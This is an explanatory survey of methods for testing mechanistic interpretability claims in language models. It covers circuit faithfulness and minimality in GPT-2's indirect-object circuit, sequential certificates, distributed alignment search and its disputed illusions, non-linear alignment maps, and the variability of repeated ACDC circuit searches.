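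Shi and colleagues also designed a more lenient test of sufficiency, which compares a circuit with random circuits from the same model. The null hypothesis is that the circuit beats less than a chosen share of random circuits, such as 90%, on faithfulness. At 90%, a circuit that fits this hypothesis would win 29 comparisons in a row less than 5% of the time, so a run of 29 wins is enough to reject it. The analyst can make the test harder by drawing random circuits with more edges.

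Shi and colleagues conclude from their tests that the published circuits are far from random subnetworks. This rules out the idea that any collection of parts would have done as well, but it does not show that a circuit is the only good one. The six heads in the jet tagger would also pass such a test at the 90% level, even though many other sets of heads probably do about as well.

### Prompts on which the explanation fails

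All the scores so far are averages over sentences from a few templates, and an average can hide complete failures. If a circuit matched the model on 95% of prompts and gave exactly the opposite logit difference on the other 5%, its average would still be 90% of the model's, higher than the original circuit's 87%. In 2024, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore searched for individual inputs on which the circuit fails.

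Wang and colleagues used their explanation to predict where the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by dropping repeated names, repeating the right name should cause errors. They repeated the right name in a sentence inserted between the two clauses, such as a remark that Mary had a good day. For comparison, they also inserted sentences that repeated the wrong name once more.

| Prompts | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
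|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Wrong name repeated again | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Right name repeated | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The prediction was correct, and the comparison shows that the extra sentence alone was not the cause. This is good evidence for the explanation because the prompts were not used to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues add that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit.

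The simple algorithm would have dropped both names and had none left to output, but the model still gave the right name the higher probability in about 77% of cases. It must use something more, such as how often or how recently each name occurs. Wang and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Mary", which their analysis of the original templates did not cover.

In 2024, Nainani and colleagues studied changes to the prompt format. Lan and colleagues cite that work as evidence that a circuit's behaviour can change substantially with the format, the data or the random seed. They recommend testing every circuit on several templates.

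### Three heads that carry the answer

The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the exact size of a circuit for this task. It used interchange interventions on pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. One prompt might end with "John gave a drink to" and the other with "Mary gave a drink to", so they have opposite answers. The intervention runs the model on the first prompt but replaces the outputs of a chosen set of heads at the last token with their outputs from the second. It succeeds if the model then ranks the second prompt's answer above the first's.

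They define circuit size as the smallest number of heads whose success rate exceeds a set threshold. To find it, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 new pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them.

They did this for GPT-2 Small and five models with the same architecture that Stanford researchers had trained. The five differ from one another only in their random seed.

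| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

All six models choose the right name at least 98.9% of the time, so accuracy does not indicate how many heads carry the answer. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 Small with the Stanford recipe, so its difference from the other five may have causes other than the seed. Those five differ from each other only at the 95% threshold. In one of them, the number of heads at that threshold went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%.

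The threshold is a free parameter, and a small change to it can change the number of heads in the circuit. GPT-2 Small's best three heads exceed the 90% threshold by half a percentage point, so a 91% threshold would require a fourth head from the pool of 14.

The smallest set, however, is much less ambiguous than the circuits in the XOR network. In each of the five Stanford models, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs passes the 90% threshold. In GPT-2 Small, only one set of three in the pool passes it, though He and colleagues did not test all 487,344 sets of three in the whole model.

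The three heads in GPT-2 small are all what Wang and colleagues named S-inhibition heads. This fits the earlier account, in which these heads steer the name movers away from the wrong name. Changing them probably redirects all later heads, including the negative and backup heads.

He et al. found three heads and Wang et al. found 26 because they were looking for different things. He et al. looked for the smallest set that can switch the answer while the rest of the model works normally. Wang et al. looked for all the heads that take part, including those that detect the repeated name and those that write the output. The three heads could not be expected to do the task alone, because they depend on earlier heads for information and on later heads to turn it into a name.

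### Certificates for claims about circuits

Researchers usually run a circuit on a batch of prompts and report whether its success rate is above a threshold. He and colleagues tested this practice on claims they knew to be false, setting the threshold half a percentage point above the best circuit's true success rate. The practice wrongly supported the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still did so 16% of the time with 2,000.

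Chance explains most of this. A set with a true success rate of 90.5% will succeed on at least 92 of 100 prompts almost 40% of the time, and so appear to beat a threshold of 91%. Testing many sets on the same prompts and reporting the best makes such a result more likely.

He and colleagues propose a certificate instead, a rule for when to stop testing and assert the claim. It asserts a false claim at most 5% of the time, however long the test runs. For a single set of heads, it works like a series of bets. Suppose the claim is that the set succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the analyst bets that the true rate is 97.5%. The analyst starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each prompt:

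- **After a success**, multiply the score by 0.975/0.9, which is about 1.083.
- **After a failure**, multiply it by 0.025/0.1, which is 0.25.

If the true rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.083 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check the score after every prompt and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Reaching 20 would take 38 successes in a row. The actual certificate spreads its bets over many possible rates, since nobody knows the true one beforehand.

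GPT-2 Small's pool of heads gives 470 candidate sets for the claim that some set of at most three heads suffices. He and colleagues average the candidates' scores and, in a simplified version of the rule, assert the claim when the average reaches 20. One good set, which they call a witness, can raise the average to 20 alone by scoring 9,400. In the example, that takes 115 successes in a row, compared with 38 for a score of 20. Searching among 470 sets therefore makes the witness's test only about three times as long. An alternative certificate that multiplied all the candidates' scores needed 5 to 143 times as many interventions in these language models.

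The gap between the witness and the threshold has a much larger effect on the number of interventions needed. Halving the gap makes the test about four times as long. GPT-2 Small's three heads are only half a point above the 90% threshold, and a typical certificate took about 94,000 interventions. The best pair in the model with seed 81 is 7.5 points above the threshold, and its certificate took about 390 interventions.

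### Why a minimum costs more to establish

One good set is enough to show that some set of three heads suffices. To show that no smaller set does, the analyst has to rule out every single head and every pair. He and colleagues did both for the indirect-object task in SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters and 480 heads:

| Claim at the 90% threshold | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Some set of three heads suffices | 216 |
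| No single head suffices | 960 |
| No pair of heads suffices | 233,210 |

The last figure is only about two interventions per pair across 114,960 pairs. Most pairs fail immediately, and a pair that succeeded 90% of the time would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time. The analyst also does not need to correct for the number of pairs, because wrongly asserting the claim would require dismissing a particular pair that does suffice, and testing the other pairs does not make that error more likely.

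Larger minimums quickly become impractical to prove. Showing that a circuit in this model needs at least four heads would require ruling out 18 million sets of three, so He and colleagues can often give only a range. On the indirect-object task, they established an exact size for only one of seven models, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters. For the largest model, Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion parameters, the range is two to seven heads.

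He and colleagues applied the certificates to these seven instruction-tuned models. The tasks were indirect-object identification, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions, in 16 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they searched for candidate sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot run. They then registered their claims and the resources they expected to use before the live test began. Only interventions made after a set had been proposed counted as evidence, so the live test was also a held-out test.

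The certificates confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a set of heads no larger than a given size is sufficient. Each certificate required between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89% of these counts fell within the range predicted beforehand. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a further sample of prompts.

He and colleagues registered only claims that had already held in the pilot run, so most were likely to pass. The success rate of almost 99% therefore does not mean that circuit claims are usually true. It shows that their method can confirm well-chosen claims with a predictable amount of work in models far larger than GPT-2 Small. The guarantee covers prompts drawn from the same templates and concerns only whether the heads can switch the answer, not what each head computes.

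### An automated checklist

Lan and colleagues suggest a cheaper check that looks at how researchers report their evidence. They gave a language model a written explanation of a circuit and asked it whether the text contained clear evidence on ten points. As an example, they used a toy explanation of an indirect-object circuit, which passed eight:

- a claim that the circuit is minimal or sparse
- evidence of sufficiency
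- evidence of necessity
- a small circuit
- tests on held-out or shifted data
- examples that were not cherry-picked
- causal interventions
- comparisons with null baselines

The explanation failed on the other two points because it covered neither several random seeds nor ties in greedy pruning. Greedy pruning removes one part at a time, always choosing the part that seems to matter least. When two parts matter equally little, the choice of which to remove first is arbitrary. If they are copies of each other, the one that remains becomes essential and stays in the circuit. Running the search again with ties broken differently would reveal the alternative circuit, which contains the other copy.

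Lan and colleagues do not consider the checklist exhaustive, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Their tool checks whether a text presents evidence, not whether the experiments support the conclusion. For instance, Wang and colleagues reported a minimality test for every head in their circuit, so their paper would probably pass on that point. However, the circuit failed Shi and colleagues' stricter minimality test.

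## Mechanisms located by fitting directions in activation space

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small carry a signal about the position of the name to avoid, but that signal may be spread over all the numbers each head outputs. To find it, researchers look for a direction in activation space, a fixed weighted sum of activations whose value tracks a variable, in this case the name's position. A variable that needs more than one number occupies a subspace spanned by several directions. Directions vary continuously, so this search has much more freedom than a search for whole heads.

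### Distributed alignment search

An interchange intervention can exchange a single direction instead of a whole component. Suppose v is a direction of length 1, a is the activation on the current prompt and a′ is the activation on another prompt. The patched activation is

a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

The product v·a is the activation's coordinate along v. The formula replaces this coordinate and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to v unchanged. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions after which the network's output matches a proposed algorithm's prediction.

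Geiger and colleagues introduced a way to search for v in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation space:

1. Run the network on two prompts and store the activations at one location.
2. Rotate both sets of activations, exchange the first k coordinates and rotate back.
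3. Let the network continue, and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation, then repeat with other prompts.

The network's weights stay fixed. The method found perfect alignments for two simple relations, equality and entailment between words. However, the representation of entailment consisted of smaller representations of the individual words, so an alignment can be perfect and still miss finer structure.

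Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k(d − k) independent numbers. The table gives this count for GPT-2 Small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions and whose MLP blocks have 3,072 neurons each.

| What the search fits | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| One direction in the residual stream | 767 |
| One direction among the neurons of an MLP block | 3,071 |
| A 20-dimensional subspace of the residual stream | 14,960 |
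| A 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP neurons | 297,200 |

The analyst also chooses the layer, the component, the token position and usually k, the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn k as well, which removes a manual choice but adds to what must be fitted. Even one direction in the residual stream can usually separate a few hundred prompts into any two groups. Making the network's output change as predicted is harder, but success on the training prompts is still weak evidence.

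### A direction that creates its own effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a fitted direction can change the output through a route that the network does not normally use. In a version of their smallest example, a network outputs its input x. It copies x to the output through a bypass, much as the residual stream carries information past an MLP block. Next to the bypass is a component with two neurons. The first holds x but has no effect on the output. The network adds twice the second neuron's value to the output, but that value is always 0, so the output is x + 2 × 0 = x.

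Suppose the input is 1, and the analyst patches in activations from a run on 5. The component's activations are (1, 0) on input 1 and (5, 0) on input 5.

| What the analyst patches | Component after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both neurons | (5, 0) | 1 |
| The diagonal direction between them | (3, 2) | 5 |

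The diagonal direction is v = (0.71, 0.71). The two runs have coordinates of 0.71 and 3.54 along it, so the patch adds 2.83 × v, or (2, 2). This changes the component to (3, 2) and the output to 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

The direction used in this last patch combines two neurons with unrelated properties. The first neuron's activation differs between the inputs, but the neuron is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it can affect the output but doesn't vary in normal runs. The patch uses the difference in the first neuron to activate the second, so an analyst who saw only this patch would wrongly conclude that the component carries x to the output.

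Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions to be common in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 Small, a block's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. Information in the residual stream can usually be recovered from the neurons, and the output weights can write in any direction of the stream. An MLP block between two communicating heads is therefore likely to contain a misleading direction, even if the block plays no part in the task.

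### Name order and landmark facts

Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal in GPT-2 Small using pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names. A successful patch makes the model prefer the wrong name. They fitted one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another in the neuron activations of that layer's MLP block. Both locations lie between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP block did not contribute significantly.

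The table shows how much of the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. Removing more than 100% of the lead means the wrong name was ahead on average.

| What they patched | Lead removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The fitted MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
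| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The fitted residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the correct name's lead, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that lead. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of this effect, as in the two-neuron example. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

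Held-out testing did not reveal the problem, because the MLP direction still worked on test prompts whose names, objects, places and templates differed from those in training. A dormant route can generalise because it is a real property of the network's weights.

The residual direction passed the checks that the MLP direction failed. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads write to it, as expected from the known circuit. But patching this direction switched more answers than replacing the whole residual stream did, which suggests that the fitted direction also exaggerates the normal signal.

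A second experiment, on factual recall, tested whether patching in activations from "The Colosseum is in" could make GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along directions fitted in MLP blocks could change the answer, but patching along only the output-relevant parts of those directions could not, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

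This result is also relevant to fact editing, in which researchers make a small change to an MLP block's output weights to change the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every patch of this kind, there is an edit with the same effect on the block's output at that token. Earlier research had found that edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Dormant routes may explain this, and they make a successful edit poor evidence of where a fact is stored.

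Makelov and colleagues use or recommend several checks:

- Patch the whole component and see whether the effect remains.
- Remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, and patch again.
- Compare how strongly the two parts of the direction distinguish between the prompts.
- Search at a bottleneck such as the residual stream, where earlier components cannot send information around the patch.
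- Trace which components write to the direction and which read from it.

The last check is easiest when researchers already know much of the circuit, as they did here. For a new task, they would have to work out the circuit first.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the fitted directions reflect how the network represents information, and that one network can have several correct descriptions.

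To see what they mean in the two-neuron example, let s be the sum of the two neurons and d the second neuron minus the first. In normal runs, s equals x and d equals −x. Since s + d is twice the second neuron, the output is x + s + d, or x + x − x. In this description, s carries x to the output and d cancels it. Patching along the diagonal changes s but not d, so the output changes. Linear algebra gives no reason to prefer the original neurons to s and d.

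Makelov and colleagues accept that the toy network has both descriptions. They consider exact cancellation less plausible in real transformers, because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components. They also regard heads and MLP blocks as meaningful units, because many earlier studies have found that the two do different kinds of work.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. They treat the bypass and the two neurons as one layer with three units and test the bypass direction, which everyone considers correct. When they remove this direction's disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject a correct direction. But they get 1.8 only if they leave the shortened vector at its new length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling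 to that length gives exactly 5.

But the diagonal direction then gives 5 as well, so the test misses the problem it was designed to detect. The test works if the analyst treats the bypass as separate from the component, because only the second neuron then remains, and patching that neuron does nothing. The result therefore depends on where the analyst draws the boundary between components.

Another objection is that the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues obtained similar results for name order, with an interchange accuracy of about 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream, and they interpret the 4% as a failure to find the variable. They also point out that the right name's lead in logits can fall by half with no practical effect, for example when its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

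That example is far from the disputed case. The right name's average lead was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of that lead reduces the odds to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change even though it rarely switches the answer. A researcher who required high interchange accuracy would still not have reported the MLP direction as the location of the variable.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, so they used thousands of free parameters to match a single example. Wu and colleagues say that such a direction fits an uninteresting algorithm, "return the other prompt's answer", and would probably fail on other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on separate ones. Geiger later co-wrote the conference version of the original paper. In it, Makelov, Lange and colleagues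 (2024) state that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

The two groups also differ over what an explanation should do. Wu and colleagues judge a proposed algorithm by how well it lets them control the network through interventions. If every intervention has the predicted effect, the algorithm describes the network faithfully under those interventions, and people can reason about the algorithm instead of the network. By this standard, a dormant route that reliably changes the output is a useful discovery.

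This guarantee covers only the interventions that researchers have tried. Someone who thinks the two-neuron component carries x to the output will expect ablating it to change the output, but setting both neurons to 0 leaves the output at 1. The description with both s and d predicts this correctly, because the ablation removes both the signal and its cancellation. Reporting s alone is therefore misleading even for someone who cares only about prediction and control. Researchers still disagree about whether a cancelling pair in a real network is a meaningful part of its mechanism or a product of the chosen coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no settled definition of the true explanation that could be used to judge this.

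Wu and colleagues also used the method to test which heads carry the position signal. Leaving out heads 6 and 10 in layer 8 reduced accuracy most, which agrees with the original circuit. But a direction fitted to head 6 alone had 0% accuracy, and one fitted to both heads stayed below 20%. They conclude that the signal is spread across the layer's heads. This conclusion concerns one variable in one layer, so it does not contradict He and colleagues' finding that three whole heads from the circuit can switch the answer.

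### Maps that can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search transforms a layer's activations with a rotation, which is a linear map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when this alignment map can be any function with an exact inverse, linear or not. The analyst applies the map to the layer's activations, exchanges some of the resulting coordinates between two runs, applies the inverse and lets the network continue.

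They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map will align any network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task. Every interchange intervention then has the effect that the algorithm predicts. The main conditions are:

- **Input-injectivity:** different inputs produce different activations, so each layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- **Output-surjectivity:** for every possible output, a layer has some activations from which the rest of the network produces it.
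- **Matching outputs:** the network and the algorithm give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

The XOR task shows why such a map exists. Suppose that the proposed variable is A OR B, and that the algorithm combines it with A NAND B. Each of the four inputs produces its own activations, so the map can identify the input and record two things: which input it was, and the value of A OR B. Exchanging only the second item between runs creates four combinations that no input produces:

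| Input on record | A OR B after the exchange | Output the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

The inverse map can send the first combination to any unused activations from which the network outputs 1, and the others to activations from which it outputs 0. Surjectivity ensures that these activations exist. Every intervention then succeeds, and the same method would work if the variable were "A but not B". The map contains the algorithm, and the network only has to keep the inputs distinct and produce an output. A rotation cannot do this in general, because it cannot choose a separate destination for each combination.

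A proof that a map exists does not show that researchers will find it by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the original experiments on hierarchical equality, a task in which the network decides whether the objects in two pairs have the same relation (both pairs equal or both unequal). With simple maps, the first layer had been easier to align with the proposed algorithms than later layers. This difference disappeared with more powerful maps, and non-linear maps exceeded 80% interchange accuracy even on networks with random weights.

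They also tested the indirect-object task on Pythia language models. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models and also aligned the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. The theorem requires matching outputs, which these models do not have, so the experiments go further than the proof. Such a model still gives wrong answers without an intervention. A perfect score can therefore come from how the map combines two runs, even if the model uses no corresponding mechanism in normal operation.

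### Limits on the map

In the causal abstraction framework, an algorithm describes a network if both respond to interventions in the same way. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the framework is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. They argue that a linear map may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while an unrestricted map can find variables that the network does not use.

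Requiring a linear map rules out the construction used in the theorem, but linear maps can still give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that makes verbs agree in number with their subjects. They imagine adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can join this neuron to the direction that controls verb number. Exchanging "man" for "woman" along the joined direction can then change "is" to "are", although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

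In a simple rotation that weights both directions equally, the patch shifts verb number by half the difference in the gender neuron's activation, so a large enough gender signal can change the verb. Unlike the dormant neuron in the earlier example, the number direction is active in normal runs, so searching at a bottleneck, which rules out dormant routes, would not rule out this one. The paper reports finding such features for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition in trained models, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

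Held-out tests can reveal that a map has memorised its training prompts. But if the activations retain enough information about the input, a powerful map can learn a general rule for the task from them. It would then succeed on new prompts even if the network had not learned that rule, so generalisation alone does not show whether the network or the map implements the rule.

A complexity penalty would favour simpler maps, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. They also found that the complexity needed for a perfect score on the indirect-object task decreased as the Pythia models trained. This suggests comparing trained and random networks at several levels of map complexity, instead of reporting one score from the most flexible map.

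*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* requires its maps between activations and outputs to be linear and not to lengthen any vector. The limit on length prevents a map from amplifying a faint trace of a variable into a strong signal. It would not exclude the diagonal direction in the two-neuron example, because measuring a coordinate along a direction of length 1 does not lengthen any vector.

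None of these limits alone establishes where a variable is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without revealing which part of the network represents each variable. A stricter definition assigns each of the algorithm's variables a separate block of the network's variables. If a fitted map creates those blocks, researchers still need to show that the network uses them in normal runs, for example by tracing what writes to a block and what reads from it.

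## Repeated circuit searches on the same task

A search that keeps or drops whole edges has less freedom than a fitted alignment map, but it still involves thousands of choices. Most published circuits come from a single search. If a second search on the same model and task returns different edges, the model may have two mechanisms, or the two circuits may be different descriptions of the same mechanism.

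### How ACDC and EAP-IG choose edges

ACDC, the program by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It pairs each normal prompt with an altered one that does not elicit the behaviour under study.

1. Take the output or, later, the next component back towards the input.
2. Pick an edge that enters it, and replace what the edge carries with its value on the altered prompt.
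3. Measure how far the predictions now are from those of the intact model.
4. Delete the edge for good if that distance grew by less than a threshold τ. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for the remaining edges, then move to the next component.

The rule for deleting an edge e is

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

Here G is the intact model, H is what remains of it so far, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The threshold τ limits how much divergence each deletion can add, but not the total. For one circuit described below, τ was 0.00063 and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.50, about 800 times τ.

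Each test also depends on which edges have already been deleted, so the order of testing can determine which of two duplicate edges stays. Conmy and colleagues tested later components before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. In one of their experiments, the order affected the result.

ACDC has to run the model at least once for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates the effects of all edges from a few runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, compare several versions, including one that adds integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Its score for an edge from component u to component v is

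score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ g(xₖ)

The numbers a and a′ are u's outputs on the normal and altered prompts. The gradient g measures how fast the metric changes with v's input. EAP-IG averages this gradient over m points, x₁ to xₘ, on the line between the two prompts' embeddings, while plain EAP uses only the gradient at the normal prompt.

The averaging matters when the metric levels off. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one, replacing 2 with 0 lowers the metric by 1. The gradient at 2 is zero, so plain EAP gives the edge a score of 0. At activations of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 0.5, by the activation's change of −2 gives −1, which matches the actual change in the metric.

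The search then keeps the edges with the largest scores. Because it scores each edge separately, the selected edges may not connect into a working circuit.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated ACDC searches on a task that a model can solve in few ways. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. It should then predict the target word. In the altered prompts, random words replace the repeated five.

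The prompts differed only in how common their words were in the models' training text. Bayat Makou and colleagues used four frequency bands with the same distribution of word lengths, and a control condition that mixed the bands. For each condition, they drew three separate sets of prompts and ran a search on each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They chose τ on the control condition and used the same value for every band.

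The circuits passed the usual checks. Each one did better than 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing it from the model reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%. The four larger models were correct at least 92.9% of the time, but the smallest was correct only 30 to 67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

The researchers compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 60 in common, have a Jaccard index of 60/140, or 0.43.

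| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, two searches within the same frequency band give circuits with an overlap of only 0.385, close to the overlap of about 0.37 between circuits for rare and common words. A researcher who ran only one search per band would miss this and might report two mechanisms. The difference between within-band and between-band overlap is statistically reliable in every model, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but most of the variation is unrelated to frequency. The overlaps are still far above chance, which is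 about 0.014 for two random sets of edges as large as the circuits in Pythia-1.4b.

One result in Pythia-1.4b did look like specialisation. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits had more edges. When they repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

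### Edges that work in every condition

The researchers next sorted edges by how many of the five conditions had selected them. The edges found in all five recovered between 14% and 71% of a full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered much more, closing at least 99% of the gap between the five-condition set and the full circuit in the four models above 70 million parameters.

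Interchangeable routes would explain why the strict set performs so badly. Suppose a step can run through edge A, B or C, and five searches find A, A, B, A and C. No edge appears in all five results, so the strict set omits the step, but the majority set still includes it through A. If larger models have more such routes, the strict set will omit more steps in them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether edges specific to one band help only with that band. They added a band's specific edges to the strict set and compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the average gain on the others. In Pythia-1.4b, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band itself and 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The ratio was between 81% and 96% in the other models. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most about 3 points.

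This test probably shows less than it appears to. In all five models, the reported gain equals the gap between the strict set and the full circuit, yet the paper also states that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. Both could be true if the edges were perfectly interchangeable, but a simpler explanation is that the test added every edge outside the strict set, including many that other bands share. In that case, the result shows that whole circuits transfer, as the accuracy columns in the table do, but reveals little about the edges unique to one band.

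A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points also remained on the original band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation method because it disappeared when they ablated with zeros. But the largest models could barely do the task with zeros, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. With average values, the three largest models showed an advantage of about 5 to 7 points, although it was not statistically significant. Weak specialisation therefore remains possible.

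The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. They used interchange interventions, copying the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into another, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. The interventions worked best in the late layers, where the model may already have found the answer, so the result is better evidence that the bands share a format for the answer than that they share the steps leading to it.

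### Keeping one edge or every edge of a component

The circuit comparisons kept only the selected edges, a test that Bayat Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. The more common and more lenient test, which they call source-level evaluation, keeps all of a selected component's outgoing edges.

The two can differ greatly because a component has many outgoing edges. In Pythia-1.4b, a head in the first layer can send information to 17 components in each of 23 later layers and to the output, which makes 392 edges. If the search selected one of them, source-level evaluation also restores the other 391. A circuit with few edges can still involve most components, and testing such a circuit this way restores much of the original model.

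In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions reached an accuracy of about 12% by themselves and about 97% together with all the other outgoing edges of the same components. This difference of 85 percentage points was the largest, and the smallest was 22 points, in Pythia-70m.

The strict set is deliberately incomplete, so its 85-point gain does not measure how much published circuits are overrated. A full circuit has much less to gain, since in Pythia-1.4b it already scores 88% at edge level. But a source-level test can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, and it gives identical scores to two circuits that have the same components but different edges.

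### A task with two known mechanisms

Finding no difference between the bands means little unless the tests can detect a real one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue in the first token determined which rule applied. The model had to either find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

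Seven models learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, the researchers ablated the attention heads and the MLP blocks in all layers but the first. In six models, ablating the heads impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers then applied the procedure they had used on the Pythia models to those six models.

| Comparison | Overlap of edges | Result of transfer |
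|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches for the same rule | 0.789 | Accuracy 99.9% as high on the other sample's prompts |
| Searches for different rules | 0.211 | Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other |

The procedure therefore detects two mechanisms when they use different kinds of component, but pretrained models may contain subtler differences. The researchers estimate that the main test could reliably detect only an advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on the original band, depending on the model. The circuits also combine all token positions, so the test cannot detect whether two bands use the same edge at different positions.

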